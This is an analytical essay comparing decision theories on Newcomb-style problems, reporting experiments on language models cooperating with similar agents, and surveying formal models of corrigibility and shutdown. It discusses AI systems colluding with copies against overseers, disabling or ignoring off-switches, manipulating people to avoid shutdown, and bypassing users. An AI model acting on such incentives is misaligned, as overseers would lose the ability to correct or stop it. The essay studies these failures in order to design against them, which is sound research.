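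FDT's recommendation also depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If your reasoning had come out differently, a predictor that models it would have made a different forecast, but the lesion would still have been there. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and smokes, whereas a simple EDT agent takes one box and abstains, and a CDT agent takes both boxes and smokes. A predictor that relied only on your age and education seems more like the lesion. If so, an FDT agent should take both boxes, even if the predictor were 90% accurate.

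Neal argues that the mechanism can matter for CDT as well. He thinks almost perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. On some views of consciousness, you couldn't tell whether you were the participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. Suppose you think the two possibilities are equally likely and care only about what the real participant wins. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of adding $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, so a CDT agent takes one box. If Neal is right, CDT and EDT disagree when the predictor is moderately good but agree again when it is almost perfect.

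### Cases that separate FDT from its rivals

In the transparent-box version of the problem, you can see whether the $1,000,000 is there. The predictor put it there only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. The prediction has to be about what you would do on seeing the million. Otherwise, someone could adopt the rule of taking one box only when the million is missing, and any prediction about that person's choice would be false.

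Suppose the million is there. An EDT agent already knows this, so its decision is no further evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes for a certain $1,001,000. A CDT agent does the same. An FDT agent compares rules instead. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the rule of leaving the $1,000 behind whenever the million is there earns an average of

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010,

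while the rule of always taking both boxes earns

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

The FDT agent takes one box even though it can see that taking both would pay $1,000 more. CDT and EDT agents would commit to the same rule if they could do so before the prediction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, since it would take one box if it couldn't see inside.

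The twin prisoner's dilemma tests a different part of the formula. You and an exact copy of you, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you get $1,000,000 each, and if you both defect, $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate. An FDT agent also cooperates, because it treats both choices as outputs of the same rule. Neither player observes anything beforehand, so updatelessness makes no difference.

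MacDermott and colleagues use these two features, updatelessness and the type of dependence, to define six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
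| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT intervenes on the rule but counts only physical effects, so it agrees with FDT about the boxes and with CDT about the twin. FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways, and someone could accept either without the other.

Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three columns. Ordinary EDT differs from both in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor then writes to ask you for $1,000, explaining that it sends this letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would mean the house has no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If one house in a hundred has them, an agent that pays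 loses an average of $10,990, because it loses $1,000,000 in one case and $1,000 in the other ninety-nine. An agent that refuses loses an average of only $10,000. CDT and FDT agents refuse, and so does an updateless EDT agent that does this calculation.

### Comparing the theories on the three criteria

EDT requires the least information about the world. MacDermott and colleagues note that we can estimate the probabilities it uses by recording what similar agents chose when they faced the same decision and what they got. CDT requires us to know what would happen under an intervention, so we would have to assign acts to agents at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. FDT requires us to know what would happen if a decision rule had a different output everywhere that anyone runs or models it. Nobody has yet explained how to find this out from observation and experiment, even in principle.

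By that standard EDT has the largest domain, with one possible gap. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent can't evaluate an act it is certain it won't perform, because it can't condition on something with probability zero. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018), which is based on his referee's report on their paper. He points out that many people have argued that such conditional probabilities can exist.

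The FDT formula is about as short as the other two, but it depends on a diagram of logical dependence, and the theory includes no method for drawing one. Drawing it is difficult because a program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a false mathematical supposition, so if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He adds that making such a supposition would leave an agent's probabilities incoherent.

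Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but consider it a technical problem. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can often work out how someone's prediction of them would change if they decided differently. That is a fair defence of trying to develop the theory, but it doesn't give us a method that two people could apply separately and be sure of reaching the same verdict. MacAskill also argues, in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), that FDT is deeply indeterminate because there is no sharp fact about when two physical systems are running the same algorithm. Until someone supplies a rule, whoever applies FDT decides which arrows to draw.

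Updateless EDT is a serious competitor to FDT because it needs only observed correlations between decision rules and outcomes, and so avoids the problem of logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Someone who likes FDT's verdicts and values simplicity has good reason to look at updateless EDT first.

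FDT looks strongest on unification. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem. FDT gives both verdicts with a single formula. Under the same formula, an agent refuses XOR blackmail, cooperates with a twin, and keeps a promise to pay the driver who rescued them from the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this last case is equivalent to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue similarly in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT solves both the counterexamples to CDT and those to EDT.

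But CDT and EDT also each derive all their verdicts from one formula. FDT's unification of its verdicts is impressive only if those verdicts are right, which the camps dispute. A supporter of CDT thinks FDT unifies some correct verdicts with several mistaken ones.

### The case for each theory and the objections to FDT

The best argument for CDT is that it seems bizarre to choose an act for anything other than its effects. The best argument for EDT is that its agents do well against a good predictor without assuming anything about causes. Critics of EDT usually cite medical cases like the smoking lesion, but an agent that notices its own craving to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, so giving in to the craving adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this reply works and recommend that philosophers abandon the lesion problem. They rely instead on XOR blackmail, where self-knowledge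 doesn't help.

FDT's main attraction is that its agents do, without precommitting, what other agents would have wanted to precommit to. Schwarz thinks this leads to insane recommendations. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and an extremely reliable judge of character asks for $1 to keep quiet. You know you will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent may refuse to pay because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

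Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer approaches everyone it expects to pay. An agent that always pays loses $1 every time, while one that always refuses loses $1,000,000 only if the blackmailer misjudges it. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if the blackmailer makes that mistake less than once in a million times. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case with a demand for $1,000, where the limit is one in a thousand. So FDT gives the verdict that Schwarz finds insane only when the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but even then an unlucky agent could be ruined for refusing to pay $1.

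MacAskill's objection is more general. He defends Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most. An agent following FDT violates this principle when it sees that the transparent box is full and still leaves the $1,000 behind. Supporters of FDT answer that agents who would take the $1,000 almost never see a full box. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes do leave with more money, but among all agents who enter the room, those who would leave the $1,000 do far better.

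A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which a CDT agent does better are improbable. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is an adequate test of a decision theory. He preferred to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He conceded that he couldn't prove his test was better.

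His other main example doesn't depend on that choice of test. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but that you would rather live miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you might well not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. The same reader objected that the father must have had a father in the same position, and so on back, which makes the story inconsistent. Schwarz answered that he had described only a significant probability, not a certainty. His example is hard to dismiss because the decision can't benefit the person who makes it. An FDT agent considers what would follow if the procedure had a different output everywhere, so the agent can end up accepting a loss for the sake of effects that come from other people's choices.

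Schwarz also suggests that CDT agents with the right goals would show most of the behaviour that makes FDT attractive. A CDT agent that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate, and one that is too proud to give in will refuse blackmail. We could therefore build cooperative agents by changing their goals instead of their decision theory, so we can't identify an agent's decision theory just by seeing that it cooperates.

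### Choosing an act and building an agent

Some of this disagreement may arise because some people are asking which act is right for an agent in a given situation, while others are asking which decision rule to give an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. Schwarz describes the second as the engineer's question. An engineer who follows CDT can still build a machine that takes one box, because the design causes the prediction if the predictor examines the machine after it is built. With the transparent boxes, the better design earns an extra $979,010 on average.

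Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. They observe that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop using CDT in cases where the prediction had yet to be made, but keep using it where the prediction had already been made. They think a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT doesn't always do so and see nothing wrong with that.

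Abram Demski proposes comparing all the theories on the same problems by the payoff that each procedure yields. This suits an engineer, but it assumes that we should be scoring procedures, and someone who wants to know which act is right need not accept that assumption.

People who design AI systems are in the engineer's position, so they have less need to settle the philosophical dispute, but they still have to specify what counts as doing well. No theory can do best in every environment, since we can always imagine someone who punishes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, though they admit they lack a precise definition of fairness. Schwarz points out that a supporter of CDT wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is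 in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

### Sjölander's measure

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in a population if a policymaker got everyone in it to follow d, for instance through education.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory. Under his definitions, CDT agents choose the act with the best average effect in the population, while followers of personal decision theory choose the act they expect to be best for themselves. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and everyone scores 1 for their better option and 0 for the other. If they all follow CDT and know these figures, they all smoke and the average score is 0.6. If they all follow personal decision theory and know which group they belong to, the average score is 1.

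He proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, and that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, given two assumptions:

- Each agent has correct beliefs about the quantities that its theory uses.
- The decision theory affects utility only through the act that the agent chooses.

The first assumption is much more demanding for personal decision theory than for its rivals. A CDT agent has to know an average, but a follower of personal decision theory has to know exactly what would happen to them under every option. Nobody with that knowledge could do better than picking the best option, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds.

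Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory. Sjölander therefore analyses it separately, assuming a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. Let q be the probability that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes if everyone follows CDT, and r the same probability if everyone follows EDT. The average winnings are then

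- CDT: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q)
- EDT: 1,000,000(1 − r).

CDT scores higher if q − r is less than 0.001, and EDT scores higher if it is more.

The 0.5005 threshold corresponds to the same figure, 0.001. A predictor with accuracy R expects two boxes from a fraction R of the people who take two and 1 − R of the people who take one. The difference is 2R − 1, which is 0.001 when R is 0.5005. But that difference describes a correlation in the existing population, while q − r measures how the predictions would change if somebody changed people's decision theory. A predictor that used only age and education might be 90% accurate and still make the same predictions after such a change, in which case CDT would score $1,000 higher. If the predictor studied people's reasoning, its predictions would change, and EDT would score higher.

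Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but he assumes that two theories which always produce the same act also produce the same predictions. FDT should therefore tie with EDT if its followers take one box and with CDT if they take both. If FDT agents take one box only when the predictor responds to their reasoning, they would get the better score each time, provided they know how the predictor works. This is a good result for FDT on a measure that nobody designed to favour it. Sjölander also assumes that agents act independently of one another, so his analysis doesn't cover the twin prisoner's dilemma. A supporter of CDT can still reply that the best theory to teach a population may not be the one that identifies the right act.

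### AI systems that interact with copies of themselves

Cole Wyeth suspects that FDT improves on CDT in very few realistic cases. This is plausible for human beings, who have no exact copies, but it is a less safe assumption for AI systems, because people can duplicate or inspect their code. AI agents that interact already often run on the same language model or closely related ones.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models respond to being told how similar another agent is to them. They instructed nine models to maximise their own points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got two points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got three and the other got none. The prompt stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, and that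 the other agent was seeing the same information. The researchers varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples at each step. They made up the similarity scores in this first experiment.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores.

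Most of the models behaved roughly as we would expect of agents that treat their own choice as evidence. Suppose there is an X% chance that the other agent will cooperate if you do, and that it will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2 × X/100 points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. When the researchers gave each player three extra points whenever the other cooperated, the calculated threshold fell to 20%, and several models started cooperating at lower scores. The models are unlikely to fit Schwarz's alternative, a CDT agent that cares about its twin. In an automated analysis of their written reasoning, they nearly always appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the total for both players, though this is evidence only as far as we can trust that reasoning.

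The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. In a second experiment, the researchers told five of them which test the score supposedly came from. Some of these tests were random die rolls or coin tosses, so their scores contained no information about the other agent. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B took this into account, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. The researchers then had the models play one another using similarity scores calculated from their real answers. The average payoff was 1.73 points when the scores came from a test of moral judgement, but only 1.02 when they came from a very difficult exam on which the models' answers often differed.

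None of this shows that cooperating is correct. Kundu and colleagues say they are unlikely to settle that question, since a causal decision theorist would defect at any score that reflected only correlation. A high average payoff doesn't settle it either, for the same reason that the winnings in Newcomb's problem don't. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the models reason more like EDT or FDT agents, because both theories recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. To separate them, researchers would need cases like XOR blackmail or the transparent boxes.

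The behaviour matters for safety whichever theory is right. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems have several systems check one another, and rely on each one finding it best to expose the others' faults. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents following some decision theories could collude against their overseers instead. Two copies of a model that treat each other's choices as linked may both stay silent, even if each would gain by reporting the other. Developers can test for this without first agreeing on a theory of rational choice.

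## Models of corrigibility that agree on the simple shutdown case

Developers who find a fault in an AI system, such as a tendency to collude with its copies, need to be able to correct the system or turn it off. Researchers have proposed several models of a system that would allow this. Under all of them, the system should stop when a well-informed person presses a working off-switch. The models differ on what it should do when the switch needs maintenance, the person lacks information, or the system can build other systems.

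### The desiderata and the simple case

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The paper calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it and anything it builds.

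To study the problem in miniature, they consider a system with a shutdown button and list five desiderata:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

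In the simplest case, the shutdown button works, the person who controls it knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes, and the system cannot build anything. All the models agree that the system should leave the button alone and stop when the person presses it.

Even in this case, we have to assume we know what shutting down means. Suppose a system controls heavy machinery on a building site. Soares and colleagues note that stopping the machines at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything the system had started could keep parts of it active for days. The models mostly leave this question open.

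### Utility indifference

We could reward the system for shutting down, but its incentives would depend on the size of the reward. Suppose the system earns 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down earns nothing, the system averages 5 by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by disabling it, after a penalty of 1. If shutting down earns 20, the system does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.

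Utility indifference, which the philosopher Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the reward so that the system expects the same amount either way. Let U_N measure success at the normal goal and U_S measure success at shutting down. If someone presses the button, the system receives U_S plus a compensating reward

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a],

where a is whatever the system did beforehand. In the example, the compensation is 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is worth only 9. The compensation doesn't depend on what the system does after the press, so the system still prefers to shut down at that point.

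Soares and colleagues prove that such a system meets the first desideratum and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up any utility to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for the machinery, and making the software obey shutdown commands would lower its utility by 0.01. The system skips this step, however much harm the machines might do after a shutdown command, because the compensation cancels any penalty for that harm.

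The formula can also give the system a strange incentive to have the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will earn the system 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the system builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads, so the formula values building the device at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to EDT, which critics accuse of managing the news.

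In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference, a version that uses interventions, as CDT does. The system considers what would happen if something outside it set the button to pressed or unpressed. Building the device no longer helps, because setting the button to unpressed doesn't change how the coin lands. The system also has a reason to prepare for shutdown, since it always gives some weight to the case where the button is pressed.

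### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses uncertainty instead of compensation. Its system tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the act and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person always decides correctly, they will switch the system off only when the act would be bad. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

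People make mistakes, so we need to know how many the system will tolerate. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability q, which is above 0.5, and −10 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. If the system waits, a good act goes ahead with probability q(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − q)e, so waiting is worth

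10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10q − 10e.

Acting at once is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1). Waiting is at least as good only while

e ≤ 1 − q.

The right-hand side is the system's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so the system defers only to someone who makes mistakes no more often than it would.

| Probability that the act is good (q) | Value of acting | Value of waiting if e = 10% | Largest error rate tolerated |
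|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

Higher stakes can favour waiting. If a bad act were worth −100 instead of −10, a system with q = 0.95 would tolerate a human error rate of up to about 34%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

The system has to use its own estimate of q, so an overconfident system may act without waiting for the person who could have corrected it. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the system believes it is 0.95, and the person errs 10% of the time. The system acts and earns 2 on average, when waiting would have earned 5.

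Sometimes a system should ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. But if the system decides for itself who makes too many mistakes to be obeyed, its designers must be able to trust its estimates of how often people make them.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a condition that does not require a system to care about people. He would train the system to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the system, which ends when it shuts down. By having no preference between two trajectories, Thornley means that the system chooses between them at random.

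He proves that, given some further conditions, such a system maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of early shutdown, and will earn 4 if that happens and 10 if it doesn't. It could spend 1 to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10%.

| Option | Earnings with early shutdown | Earnings with late shutdown | Ordinary expected value |
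|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chance at 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Spend 1 to reduce it to 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser would spend the money. Thornley's system compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and keeps the money because doing so gives the higher number in both comparisons. It would do the same if the numbers counted paperclips or anything else its designers never meant it to pursue. Thornley therefore regards the condition as a third line of defence, in case training fails both to make a system do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

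Rubi Hudson objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026) that the condition falls short of corrigibility because a system can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose the system could spend 1 unit of money now to gain 100 if it survives, and its chance of survival is one in a thousand. Spending the money loses about 0.9 units on average. A system that gave short and long lives equal weight would still spend it, and so would use its last moments to prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have.

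### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the behaviour that would keep a person in control, whatever mechanism produces it. Their example is a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep users talking. It could talk a user out of ending the conversation, or it could ignore the request to stop. They call a system shutdown instructable if it satisfies three conditions:

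- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the system and anything it has built shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what the person knows, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" proves that a shutdown instructable system has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Caution is necessary because a system could otherwise make turning it off so disastrous that even a vigilant person would leave it on.

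The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant person has no reason to shut the system down.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to build in because both depend on what is truly good for the person. If designers could specify that, they could tell the system to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the problem and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising acts that are hard to reverse.

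### Ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward a system for deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The designer gives the safety scores such large weights that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

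In the off-switch example with q = 0.95 and e = 0.1, acting scores 0.5 higher than waiting on the task. Nayebi's deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting. With a weight of 50 on deference and 1 on the task, and leaving the other scores aside, waiting scores higher overall by 100 − 0.5 = 99.5. The system therefore waits however confident it is and however often the person errs, so it would also wait for the toddler.

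Soares and colleagues had already objected to making a system safe by adding penalties. If the system still has a reason to mislead its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's weights prevent the system from trading truthfulness for task reward, but they don't stop it from using true statements to mislead. He says the remaining problem is to learn accurate scores, which leaves much of the original difficulty unsolved.

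### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts with any ordinary goal and modifies it. His main example is a system that has to reach a target on a grid. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, while a longer route would prevent the request.

The transformation first lets the system refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to take the longer route. It then rewards each act immediately, without regard to later rewards, with the value the act would have under the original goal if the system refused all requests. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, taking the longer route reduces that value by 1, the chance of a request on the direct route is 50%, and the bonus is 0.1.

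| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Longer route, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Longer route, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The system now does best by taking the direct route and accepting any request. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance until someone makes a request, provided that the original goal does not depend on the system's future goals and that an act has the same effects whichever goal the system has. He also notes that a system might still prevent requests if doing so carried no penalty, so designers should ensure that interference carries at least a small one.

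### Maintaining the switch and informing the person

A system that doesn't interfere with its off-switch may still let it break. Utility indifference gives a system no reason to spend resources on repairs. The same is true of Thornley's condition if a repair changes only the time of shutdown, and of Hudson's transformation unless the original goal calls for repairs. In the off-switch game, however, a system with q = 0.8 and e = 0.1 expects 1 more unit of utility from waiting than from acting, so it would give up as much as 1 unit to keep the switch working.

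Nayebi proves that his system will not reduce the chance that the switch works. But his score penalises any change in that chance, so it also penalises repairing a broken switch. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' informal requirement that a corrigible system repair its safety measures or report the damage.

Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which both kinds of indifference fail to keep the person informed. The person is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and the system can manipulate them so that they may not ask for shutdown when they want it. Systems with either kind of indifference choose to manipulate the person. Under utility indifference, the person's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down immediately.

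A system that tries to learn what the person wants can also go wrong. In another of their examples, a person has one of three preferences and reports it to the system, which can distort the report. A system that thinks it knows how the distortion works may choose to distort the report and then decode it. If it is wrong about how the person responds, the person gets −2/3 on average, instead of the 2/3 they would have got if the system had followed the undistorted report.

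Nayebi's system does not lie, but it gets the maximum truthfulness score even if it says nothing. It will volunteer information only if doing so helps with the task and does not lower its other scores.

### Private information

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. Its main example is an assistant that writes code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

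| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant that maximises the user's payoff therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

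The assistant can solve the problem by telling the user which kind of code it has written. Always asking then yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has observed, or if the user already knows everything relevant that it has observed.

Partial improvements in what the user knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who learns the full version number instead of just its first digit can earn an average of 4/3 instead of 1, but only if the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the assistant send more messages makes it defer less often.

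Nayebi's single-step theorem holds regardless of what each side knows, because his system always waits. In the file example, waiting earns 1 if the assistant can't communicate and up to 2 if it can. The system gives up as much as 0.75 for this guarantee in the first case and nothing in the second, so someone using his model has good reason to give the system a clear way to explain its proposals.

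### Successors

Utility indifference fails for systems that build other systems, for the same reason it fails for the software controlling the machinery. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference succeeds if obedience is possible and indifference is enough to ensure vigilance and caution. They also give a counterexample in which indifference does not ensure vigilance.

Hudson extends his transformation to successors by penalising every act that creates an incorrigible system. His proof assumes that designers already know which acts do this. He suggests that, in the short term, they could approximate these acts as those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

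Nayebi stipulates that successors inherit all five scores, then gives a theorem for a series of steps. Its conditions are much more restrictive than they first appear. Let γ be the factor by which the system discounts rewards at each step. The theorem requires a certain safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That margin is smaller than the weight on avoiding large effects, while the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if

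8γ/(1 − γ) < 1,

which means γ must be below 1/9. A reward one step away would have to count for less than a ninth as much as one now. If the scores or the planning contain errors, the theorem's limit on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step.

Nobody can make up for this by checking every possible successor. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system and environment, whether the system will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible.

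The table compares the models on the four harder cases. A dash marks a case that none of these theorems or counterexamples settles.

| Model | Maintaining the switch | Informing the person | Private information | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Fails | Fails | — | Fails |
| Causal indifference | Succeeds under conditions | Fails | — | Succeeds under conditions |
| Off-switch game | Succeeds while waiting is worth more than acting | Can fail if the system misjudges the person | Can fail unless the person knows, or can learn, what the system knows | — |
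| Thornley's condition | Fails if repairs cost anything | — | — | — |
| Shutdown instructability | Required by obedience | Required as far as vigilance needs it | Average value of at least zero, whatever the person knows | Required by obedience |
| Ranked utilities | Protects a working switch but penalises repairs | Rules out lies but not silence | Succeeds for a single step | Succeeds if successors inherit the scores and γ is below 1/9 |
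| Corrigibility transformation | No reason to pay for repairs | — | Accepts requests even if it can't observe everything | Succeeds if designers know which acts create incorrigible systems |

### Breadth, simplicity and unification

Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability has the largest domain because it applies to any decisions the system can make and any way the person might behave, whereas the off-switch game assumes the person is at least roughly rational. Shutdown instructability does well in the table because it is a definition, so it can simply require the right behaviour, while the other models have to produce it.

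A framework can also be broad by applying to more kinds of goal. Thornley's condition and Hudson's transformation apply even to systems with goals their designers didn't intend. The off-switch game assumes the system is already trying to serve the person, so its calculation with q and e does not apply if training fails to achieve that.

Thornley's condition is the simplest. It fits in a sentence and does not mention human preferences, which he thinks will make it easier to train. Nayebi's model is the most complicated, with five scores, five weights and a designer's choice of which side effects to measure. The off-switch game is less simple than it looks, because building a system on it requires choosing starting probabilities about what people want and a model of how they make mistakes. Carey and Everitt's example of the distorted report shows how much can depend on these choices.

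The off-switch game explains the most behaviors with a single cause, which is uncertainty about what the person wants. A system with this uncertainty has a reason to stop when asked, keep its switch working and learn from the person's decisions. If we find that it defers in one case, we can be more confident that it is uncertain enough to defer in similar ones. Nayebi's model scores deference and truthfulness separately, so good evidence that a system defers is only weak evidence that it is truthful.

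This kind of connection can be evidence that a hypothesis is true, but it can be a weakness in a design, because one fault may disable everything that depends on the same source. In the off-switch game, overconfidence removes a system's reasons to wait, to maintain the switch and to listen. A fault in Nayebi's truthfulness score might leave deference intact, so a safety engineer could sensibly prefer Nayebi's less unified model.

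### Rivals and requirements

Some of these models are compatible because they serve different purposes. Shutdown instructability sets a standard, while indifference, ranked utilities and the corrigibility transformation are ways of building a system that might meet it. Nayebi combines two of them. He shows that a system with his ranked utilities is obedient, assumes that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is safe, and concludes from Carey and Everitt's theorem that the system benefits the person on average. A developer could also train a system to satisfy Thornley's condition in case other safeguards fail, or limit its optimisation, as quantilizers do by choosing at random among good options.

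The models are real rivals when they prescribe opposite actions in the same case. A system built on the off-switch game ignores the toddler and runs legacy code without asking, while Nayebi's system waits in both cases.

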